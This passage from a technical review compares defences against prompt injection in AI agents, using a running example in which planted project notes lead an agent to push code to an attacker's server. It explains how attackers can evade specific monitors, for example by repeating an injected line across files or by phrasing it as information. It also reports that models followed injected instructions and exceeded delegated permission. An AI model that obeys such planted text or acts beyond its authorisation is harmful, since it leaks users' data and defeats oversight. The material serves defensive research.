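With μ at 0.3, θ at 0.5 and 100 prompts, the bound is e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. Each check would take 100 masked runs, and the bound holds only if μ is below θ. When a user has asked the agent to carry out a document's instructions, the masked runs will tend to carry them out too. The expected similarity, μ, is then probably above θ, in which case adding prompts makes a false alarm more likely.

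### Weakening the outside text

AttriGuard keeps the user's request and rewrites the tool outputs instead. It has three kinds of rewriting:

- It turns code-like structures into ordinary sentences.
- It turns commands into third-person reports, so an order to pay an invoice becomes a remark that, according to the text, someone should pay it.
- It weakens claimed reasons, so that a payment "required to complete this task" becomes one that the text claims is relevant.

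The default setting uses the first two. AttriGuard then asks the agent for its next action again, with the rewritten outputs but the same record of past actions, which stops the second run from drifting into a different plan. If the agent makes the same call, AttriGuard lets it run. If the agent chooses the same tool with different arguments, a language model compares both versions with the user's request and decides whether to allow the call. If the agent doesn't choose that tool again, AttriGuard blocks the call, returns a warning and lets the agent continue.

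He and colleagues tested AttriGuard on 882 AgentDojo cases with four kinds of attack. The average attack success rate fell from 16.9% to zero with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 15.5% to zero with Llama-3.3-70B. Without attacks, task completion fell from 59.8% to 54.4% with Llama but rose from 57.6% to 67.4% with Gemini. Since there were no attacks to block, the rise may come from an instruction AttriGuard adds, which tells the agent to issue independent calls together. Removing that instruction lowered task completion by about three points with GPT-4.1 mini. Under attack, the average running time nearly tripled, from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds with Gemini and from 14.2 to 41.2 seconds with Llama.

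The strength of the rewriting affects how many attacks succeed. With only the first kind, 12.2% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 mini in a test where the default setting stopped them all. Having the agent always work from the rewritten text also stopped every attack, but completed tasks fell from 70.6% to 61.8%, because the rewriting can lose details that tool arguments need.

An attacker that knew the defence and had 200 tries at each of 61 cases beat AttriGuard in four cases with Gemini, compared with 50 cases for MELON. All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The planted text now only mentioned that more information was available at the site, rather than containing an order, and the user's task gave the agent a reason to look. A line in the notes giving the repository's new address would probably survive the rewriting in the same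 way, since the user has already asked for a push.

### Removing one output at a time

*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each piece of text contributes to a proposed call. Let P be the probability that a model gives the call when it has all the text, and P₋ₓ the probability after removing piece x. The influence of x is then

influence of x = (ln P − ln P₋ₓ) / number of tokens in the model's proposed action

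CausalArmor treats the user's request and each tool output as separate pieces. By default, it flags any output that has more influence than the request. The example below uses invented probabilities for a 20-token push.

| Text removed | Probability, contractor named in the request | Probability, contractor named only in the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The user's request | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
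| The notes | 0.4 | 0.0005 |

When the programmer has named the contractor, the request has an influence of 0.345 and the notes 0.011, so CausalArmor allows the push. When only the notes name the contractor, the request has an influence of 0.115 and the notes 0.345, so CausalArmor flags the notes. Unlike MELON, CausalArmor can also catch a plain statement of the new address, because the agent could hardly guess the address without that statement. But it would also flag a notice of a genuine server move.

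When CausalArmor flags a tool output, a second model rewrites it, with instructions to remove commands and keep facts relevant to the request. CausalArmor also blanks out the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the output, then has the agent choose its action again. When that reasoning was left in, the average attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 1.8%, because the agent sometimes acted on its own earlier notes about what it had to do.

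CausalArmor saves time by testing only consequential actions, such as sending, writing or executing. It gets the probabilities from a small open model, Gemma 3 12B, because those of commercial models are usually unavailable. On AgentDojo with Gemini 3 Pro, the average success rate of three kinds of attack fell from 6.5% to 0.1%. The share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 92.8% to 86.6%, and running time rose by 22%.

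Kim and colleagues also used DoomArena, a retail test in which the attacker follows the conversation and rewrites the product catalogue to suit it. Attack success fell from 88.9% to 3.7%, while task completion fell from 73.6% to 71.0% and running time rose by 38%.

Removing one output at a time can miss an attack when two outputs contain the same injected text. Suppose the attacker puts the contractor's address in both the notes and the installation guide, and the agent reads both. Removing the notes might lower the probability only from 0.5 to 0.45, an influence of 0.005, because the address is still in the guide. Removing only the guide would have the same small effect, so neither output's influence would exceed the request's 0.115. Kim and colleagues accept that an attacker could spread influence across several outputs, and they suggest testing groups of outputs in future. They argue that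 such an attack is difficult because a successful attack usually needs one decisive instruction, but repeating a line doesn't seem very difficult for an attacker who can edit two files.

### Four dry runs after each tool output

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines a masked request with cleaned text. Each time a tool returns something, AgentSentry asks the agent for its next action under four conditions, without carrying any of them out. It gives an action 2 points if it includes a high-impact call, such as sending data, 1 point if it includes only a read-only call or strays from the user's goal, and 0 otherwise. With a planted order to push, the scores might be:

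| Request in the dry run | Notes as received | Notes with instructions removed |
|---|---|---|
| "Push it" | 2 | 2 |
| Neutral prompt | 2 | 0 |

The bottom row shows the effect of the notes alone. Under the neutral prompt they raise the score by 2, so they can produce a push by themselves. AgentSentry raises an alarm when this effect is large enough and the real agent also proposes an action that scores above zero. It can also raise one when the outside text has gained influence and the request has lost it over the last two or three tool outputs. After an alarm, it removes the instructions from the outside text, has the agent revise its action, and continues the task.

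Averaged over three kinds of attack on AgentDojo, AgentSentry reduced the attack success rate from 26.2% to zero with GPT-4o. Under attack, the agent completed 73.9% of tasks with AgentSentry and 50.4% without it. When there was no attack, it completed 78.4% either way. AgentSentry makes up to four extra model calls per tool output, so a task with ten outputs could need 40 extra calls.

The defense depends mostly on the comparison with cleaned text. In a test on office tasks with Qwen3-Max, 22.5% of attacks succeeded when this comparison was removed, but only 1.1% succeeded when the trend over several outputs was removed. Removing the trend may have had little effect because AgentDojo's attacks usually work as soon as the agent reads them, which leaves slow takeovers largely untested.

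Zhang and colleagues state that the request's total effect should equal its direct effect plus the effect of the outside text, apart from sampling error. But in their worked example, these three figures at the first tool output are 0, 1 and 1, which don't fit the equation. The simpler alarm rule doesn't rely on it, so the results may still stand, but the causal reading of the numbers is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper also gives a false-positive rate of zero for every defence, including a classifier that cut completed tasks from 78.4% to 41.2%, so this rate can't include all the harm that defences do to ordinary work.

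### Finding the influential text by its attention weights

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) passes the request, the outside text and the proposed action through an open model, without running the agent again, and records the attention weights, as AlignSentinel does. It finds the three ten-token stretches that the action draws on most and keeps them with up to 150 tokens before each and 50 after. A second small model then reads these passages with the request, the action and a list of rules, and decides whether they contain an injection. One rule exempts harmless instructions that the user's task requires.

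With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the success rate of one kind of attack fell from 31% to 1% and that of another from 32% to zero, while the share of tasks completed fell from 73% to 70%. With GPT-4o mini on InjecAgent, the success rate of the basic attacks fell from 24% to 4%. On WASP, a test of web-browsing agents, attack success fell from 31% to 2% with no drop in completed tasks. Each check took 8.2 seconds, and Wang and colleagues recommend running it only before risky actions.

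Finding the cause may not explain much of this success. When the second model received all the outside text instead of the selected passages, the results on AgentDojo were almost the same, so on short tasks AgentWatcher is mostly a language-model judge with good rules. Selecting passages helped more with long inputs. In a code-completion test, it reduced the success rate of one kind of attack from 10% to 3%.

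Attention is also weaker evidence of a cause than a repeated run. A model can attend heavily to a passage that doesn't change its decision, and when the agent runs on a closed model such as GPT-4o, the attention weights come from a different model. Signals from inside the agent's own model would avoid the second problem, but they can also mislead. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that models represent planted text written in a user's style mostly as user text. A probe for an instruction's source could therefore attribute the attacker's instruction to the user.

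### The results side by side

The table gives one AgentDojo result for each method, averaged over the attacks that each paper used.

| Method | Agent's model | Attacks succeeding, without and with | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | GPT-4o | 16.1%, 0.2% | 80.4%, 68.0% | About twice the model calls |
| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9%, 0% | 57.6%, 67.4% | 2.8 times the running time under attack |
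| CausalArmor | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.2%, 0.5% | 53.6%, 56.3% | 1.3 times the running time without attacks |
| AgentSentry | GPT-4o | 26.2%, 0% | 78.4%, 78.4% | Up to four model calls per tool output |
| AgentWatcher | GPT-4o | 31.5%, 0.5% | 73%, 70% | 8.2 seconds per check |

All five methods nearly eliminate these attacks, so the table can't rank them on security. The attacks and versions of AgentDojo also differ between rows, and each group reported results for its own method.

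MELON is the only one of the five methods that the other groups tested, and their results vary a lot. In their tests, it reduced the task completion rate by 3 to 22 percentage points. With Llama-3.3-70B, Zhu and colleagues had measured a fall in attack success from 28.5% to 1.3%, but He and colleagues, using a partly different set of attacks, found a fall from only 15.5% to 10.5%. The other four methods might also show weaker results when other groups test them.

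### When the user wants outside text to decide

The main objection to all these tests is that users often want outside text to influence the agent. A programmer who tells an agent to "do what the ticket asks" lets whoever wrote the ticket choose the agent's actions. The ticket will then be a cause of every call the agent makes, whether or not the ticket is genuine.

MELON tends to block both kinds of ticket. It raised false alarms on nine of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, and in all nine the user had asked the agent to act on outside instructions. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the bill says which account to send the money to. The agent also makes the payment in the masked run, so MELON blocks it. Zhu and colleagues reply that these are real security risks because the agent would be following unverified instructions. Their concern is reasonable, since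 a forged bill would look much the same, but MELON also stops the user from paying a legitimate bill.

AttriGuard would tend to make the opposite mistake. Its second run still includes the user's request to do what the ticket asks, so a ticket rewritten to only report that the agent should send some files can still lead to the same call. He et al. exclude such cases. They removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases, some because the user had let outside text fully determine the action and others because the attack involved no tool call.

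Partial delegation stays within scope. If a user wants an email sent to Alice when a web page is in English and to Bob otherwise, the page's language may determine which of them receives it, but sending the email to Carol because of an injected instruction still counts as an attack. For full delegation, He and colleagues argue that the test gives the right answer because the user authorised the action, and that it was never meant to check whether the ticket is authentic.

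CausalArmor and AgentSentry offer a compromise by cleaning the text and letting the agent continue. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a landlord's notice, which announces a rent increase of 100. An attacker has added an order to send money elsewhere. After CausalArmor removes the order and blanks out the agent's reasoning, the agent goes back to updating the rent payment. The cleaning works here because the planted order has nothing to do with rent. If the attacker had changed the landlord's account number instead, the cleaning model would have had no obvious basis for removing the new number.

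AgentWatcher bases the decision on its rules. An operator can add a rule that treats instructions from Alice's email as harmless when the user has asked the agent to read it. This rule permits the delegation without allowing instructions from every other source, but it also allows any instructions an attacker manages to put in Alice's email.

AgentDojo contains few tasks of this kind, so it makes methods that distrust outside instructions look better than they are. Li, Wen and colleagues designed AgentDyn partly to correct this, by including open-ended tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful. They found that almost all the existing defences they tested either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. When Wang and colleagues ran AgentWatcher on AgentDyn with GPT-4o, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 48.3% of ordinary tasks. They compared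 this with published results for nine other defences, none of which combined such a low attack success rate with relatively good task completion. Wang and colleagues still concede that it is hard to avoid any loss of completed tasks, because helpful and malicious instructions can be inherently difficult to tell apart.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, the survey that counted 34 defences unable to support such tasks, introduces AgentPI, another benchmark for these tasks. No defence tested on it combined high security, high task success and low delay. Many had done well on earlier benchmarks by suppressing outside text, and they failed when the agent needed that text to decide what to do.

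## When nothing the monitor can observe differs

A causal test can show that an agent took a server's address from the project's notes, but not whether the project has really moved there. A monitor could check the team's chat or earlier pushes for confirmation. If the attacker has made those match too, for example by taking over a maintainer's account, the monitor has the same evidence it would have after a real move. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that autonomous agents will increasingly face such cases, and that under any policy they will then follow some attackers' instructions or refuse some legitimate requests.

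### What makes an action appropriate

The argument builds on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. Under this theory, whether someone may share information depends on the setting as well as the content. For example, a doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. The norms of a setting cover five things: the sender, the receiver, the subject (the person whose information it is), the type of information, and the authority or condition under which it may flow.

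Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend these five parameters from sharing information to any action an agent takes. The push to an unfamiliar address would break down like this:

| Parameter | Question about the action | The push |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who originated the request? | The programmer asked for a push, and whoever edited the notes supplied the address |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | Whoever runs the server at that address |
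| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The owners of the code |
| Type of information | What does the action transfer or change? | Unpublished code |
| Authority | Who permitted it, and within what limits? | The words "push it", plus a claim that the project has moved |

An agent can get all five right and still misjudge whether the action is legitimate. Suppose an email asks an assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may take their business elsewhere. The sender is who they appear to be and claims no permission from the user. Confirming serves the user's interests if the story is true, but the sender could have invented it as an attack that appeals to those same interests.

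### The argument and its formal version

The informal argument has three premises:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts about its context, such as who asked for it and on what authority.
2. For any such fact, an attacker can supply a false version that would make the action appropriate if it were true.
3. When the agent has to decide, it can't check all of these claims.

Accepting unchecked claims will therefore let some attacks through, while rejecting them will block some honest requests. The first premise is hard to dispute, and the second is plausible because writing a false claim takes almost no effort. Most disagreement will probably be about the third, since an operator can add checks.

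The formal version describes two states of the world. In w⁺ the action is appropriate, and in w⁻ it is not. The agent's observation in a state w has two parts:

O(w) = (z(w), u(w))

Here z(w) is the evidence the agent has verified, and u(w) is everything else it has, including unverified claims, its memory and the conversation so far. The theorem applies to a pair of states w⁺ and w⁻ if their observations are the same, O(w⁺) = O(w⁻), and an attacker can produce the unverified part of w⁻ by changing only inputs the attacker controls, without contradicting the verified part.

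A policy gives the probability of acting after each observation. Because the observation is the same in both states, so is the probability, p. The attack therefore succeeds with probability p, and the policy blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − p:

p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the two error rates must be 50% or more. If the policy involves no randomness, one of them is 100%.

In the push example, w⁺ is a world where the project has moved and a maintainer has written the new address in the notes. In w⁻, an attacker has written the same line. The programmer says "push it" in both worlds.

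| Policy | Attacks that succeed | Legitimate pushes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the new address | 100% | 0% |
| Use it half the time | 50% | 50% |
| Never use it | 0% | 100% |

The table would be the same for a more capable model. This is the limit set by total variation distance, described earlier, when the distance is zero. If the attacker's imitation is imperfect and the distance is 0.2, the two error rates must still add up to at least 80%.

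The theorem doesn't determine which error is preferable. That depends on how common the attacks are and how much harm they do. Suppose one in 1,000 of these notices is false, and a leak does as much harm as 500 needless refusals. The average harm per notice is then equal to 0.5 refusals if the agent always pushes and about 1 if it never does, so it should push. If a leak is as bad as 2,000 refusals, the average harm from always pushing rises to 2, and the agent should refuse. Choosing at random gives an average harm between those of the two fixed policies, so it never beats the better one. But an agent known to push every time would probably attract more false notices, which would raise the average harm from pushing.

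### Whether such cases exist

The proof assumes that the pair of states exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say it doesn't show that such a pair exists in every deployment. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker can control, and which norm determines whether the action is right.

Malicious and benign cases that look identical are easy to find when the monitor receives only the command. They become rarer as the monitor gains sources that the attacker can't alter. For example, if the monitor can check a project's current location with the company that hosts its code, an attacker who has edited only the notes can no longer make the two cases look the same. The attacker would also have to change the host's record, and an attacker who can do that may not need the agent.

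A corollary extends the theorem to an operator who can choose among several sets of checks. If every available set leaves at least one action with an indistinguishable pair, the operator faces the trade-off whichever set they use. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect this condition to hold because attackers can invent an endless variety of contexts, while each kind of check covers only some of them.

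That argument is persuasive for an assistant with free use of someone's inbox, where almost any message might justify a reply. It is less persuasive for an agent with few ways to do harm. An attacker can invent any number of reasons for pushing code to a new server, but the operator can check the server's address without judging the reason. The drawback is that a legitimate new server stays blocked until someone approves it.

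Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's automated attacker nearly always got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised reply, and the best of its emails worked unchanged on three other models 63% to 93% of the time. These results show that the agents believed false claims, but not that the claims were impossible to check. An operator has a record of what the user told the assistant, and could expose many false claims of permission by comparing them with that record.

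### What a longer history adds

More history helps the monitor only if that history would differ between the benign and malicious cases. A thousand earlier pushes to the old server would look the same whether or not the project has since moved. A colleague's push to the new server last week is useful evidence, provided the attacker couldn't have faked it.

History can also help an agent work out what its user meant to delegate. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this with 300 invented conversations about email, code, project management and finance. In one, a campaign manager lets the assistant create and update tasks whenever a colleague called Lena asks. The assistant carries out five such requests from Lena. She then asks it to mark a task as high priority, which the researchers count as outside the permission, so the assistant should check with the manager. In other conversations the last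 request is more serious, such as approving an expense when the user has only allowed the assistant to retrieve reports.

The table shows how often three models carried out the last request, with and without the earlier exchanges.

| Model | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

When they had a history, the models still carried out 93% to 94% of permitted requests, so they hadn't simply become more reluctant to act. But two of the three exceeded their permission in about a quarter of cases.

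One reason may be that the histories contain only requests the user had allowed, so they fit a broad permission almost as well as a narrow one. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, a manager who lets Lena update tasks might well be happy for her to change their priority.

The experiment doesn't test how well agents spot deception, because none of these conversations has an attacker. It measures only how well they infer permission. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that history could also help an attacker, who might shape the early exchanges so that a later request seems normal.

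### Getting evidence from somewhere else

The theorem stops applying to a pair of states once the agent obtains a fact that differs between them. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, tested how much one such fact can help monitors detect unauthorised actions. They built pairs of agent tasks that are identical except for one detail, such as a line of policy or the status of a ticket, which determines whether the agent may take a certain action. The monitors' AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.51 when the agent acted before reading that detail, and between 0.77 and 0.95 when it acted afterwards.

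The design guaranteed near-chance scores because the two tasks are identical up to that point. Reading the agent's internal activations couldn't help, since the text and the model's weights fully determine those activations. Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that a monitor needs a separate channel to fetch the deciding fact before the agent acts.

One such channel is a cryptographic signature. *CONTINUITY* (2026) describes signed permissions that each cover a single value in a single place. For example, a trusted party might sign the exact identifier of one version of a program, and the agent could then deploy that version even though the identifier came from an outside source. The signature is tied to that identifier, so an attacker can't reuse it for another version. For the push, whoever runs the team's servers could sign the new address, and any other address in the notes would fail the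 check.

However, a valid signature proves only who made a statement, not that the statement is true (*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, 2026). For example, a supplier can sign an invoice for work that was never done.

An agent can check a claim against outside records. An agent that receives an email saying a refund was approved could look up the approval in the finance system. This works only if someone keeps such records, the agent can read them, and the attacker can't write to them.

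The user is often the best source of the missing fact, especially when that fact is what the user wants. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email contains two requests. The user has authorised the first, an internal job such as creating a ticket, but has not approved the second, a message to an outside contact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in six scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 and GPT-5.2 in 65. When the user had added that outside messages needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

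Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) also found, in *AutoDojo*, that attacks succeed much more often when the user names no action and leaves the choice to whatever the agent reads. With a precise request, fewer actions could pass for what the user wanted.

But asking the user helps only if the user knows something the agent doesn't. If an attacker is using a maintainer's stolen account, the programmer has read the same notes and announcement as the agent, and may approve the push in good faith. Phoning the maintainer would help, but few people will do that for every push.

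### Separating the plan from the data

If no new evidence is available, the operator can still limit what an undetected attack can achieve, for example by stopping untrusted text from influencing important actions.

CaMeL, a design published in 2025, does this with two language models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how a planning model turns the user's request into a short Python program that fixes which tools the agent will use and in what order. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and can fill in values, such as a date from an email, but can't change the program. An attacker could still manipulate those values, so CaMeL records where each one came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, and checks these records against a written policy before every tool call.

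If the programmer says "push it", the planning model writes a program that pushes to the address in the project's settings. The model never receives the notes, so the line in them about a new server has no effect. If the programmer says "push to the address in the notes", the program can fetch that address, but the system marks it as coming from the notes, and a strict policy would block its use as a destination.

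CaMeL is one form of information-flow control, a long-established method in computer security that labels data and tracks those labels as the data move. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two basic rules, one for trust and one for secrecy. Under the trust rule, anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted, and the agent may take an important action only if its decision is based entirely on trusted data. Under the secrecy rule, a summary of two files may go only to people who are allowed to read both. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read the other, only Bob and Carol may receive the summary.

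Kolluri and colleagues' system lets a tool send data out if the decision to call it rests on trusted text or if the recipient is authorised to read the data. Pushing the code to the attacker's server after the agent has read the untrusted notes meets neither condition, so the system would block the push however convincing the notes were.

### What the separation costs

The system would also stop the push to the team's real new server until somebody authorised it. The theorem still applies to strict separation, which sets p to zero, so all of its errors come from blocking legitimate actions.

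Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's main objection is that a system that ignores all outside claims will also ignore true ones. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The system will withhold the refund even when the approval is real. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) raises a similar concern about agents that need to follow outside documentation.

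How much this matters depends on the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the drop in completed tasks with CaMeL on AgentDojo as comparatively modest. But Li and colleagues, who designed AgentDyn, count only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads. All of AgentDyn's tasks require this, and Li and colleagues report a severe drop in completed tasks on it for CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan.

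Restricting which tools an agent may use can also reduce the number of tasks it completes. Ma and colleagues tested five defences that had stopped nearly all of a benchmark's fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o mini. Attacks that adapted to the defence got past four of them, including PIGuard, against which the attack success rate rose from zero to 28.0%. The exception was Progent, which limits tool calls to a policy based on the user's request. In Wang and colleagues' tests on AgentPI, however, Progent reduced task completion to below 30%. It stopped attacks that switched the agent to a forbidden tool but did little against those that changed only a value passed to a permitted one, as a false address in the notes would.

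Kolluri and colleagues accept that information-flow control has reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but consider the usual comparison with an undefended agent unfair. The undefended agent completes more tasks partly because the comparison leaves out the approvals that a careful operator would require before each important action. When they counted those approvals, a basic version of information-flow control reduced them by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks. Their own agent, Prudentia, which takes the information-flow rules into account when planning, reduced them by a factor of up to 1.9.

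Prudentia needs fewer approvals partly because the user can vouch for data instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can vouch for the email once rather than approve ten actions, and the agent then treats it as trusted. But the user is then vouching for everything in the email, including any line they skimmed over. Kolluri and colleagues measured approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that the human would say yes, so their figures don't show how often people would approve something harmful.

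Operators can also apply the rules more selectively. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that assigning sensitive tools to particular agents can reduce the loss of useful work. For example, one agent might read the notes while another, which never receives them, has permission to push. The analysis doesn't run any language models, so real agents might behave differently.

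*Trident* (2026) accepts some untrusted values within limits. In its example, the agent can pay an amount taken from an untrusted invoice if the amount is below a cap, but can't take the recipient from an untrusted source. An attacker who inflates the bill then gains nothing directly, and the user can't lose more than the cap on each payment. The push has no obvious equivalent, since a single push can leak the whole project. The closest may be to give the agent access only to the code it needs for the task.

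### Sending risky calls to a person

Human review can be much less disruptive if it covers only a few dangerous actions. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested this in *LivePI* on OpenClaw, an agent they ran on a real server with working email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. They tried 169 attacks, with goals such as forwarding private emails or switching off the firewall.

One defence first scans incoming text for known attack patterns. Before each tool call, fixed rules then allow the call, block it or send it to a person, depending on the tool, its arguments and whether the session has handled suspicious material. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the agent's model, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to zero. The agent made 899 tool calls on 123 ordinary tasks. The defence sent eight of those calls to a person and blocked one, or about one interruption for every 14 tasks.

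These results are very good, but Zhao and colleagues warn against treating them as evidence of general protection. They wrote seven of the rules for the resources in their test, and tested the defence with only one model. Those rules did not cover many of the tools in the ordinary tasks, so an agent with more sensitive access would probably interrupt its user more often.

The zero also depends on counting an attack as stopped once the system has sent it to a person, which assumes that the person will refuse. That assumption is reasonable for an order to switch off the firewall, but much weaker for a push to an address that appears in the project's own notes, unless the reviewer has another way to find out whether the project has moved.
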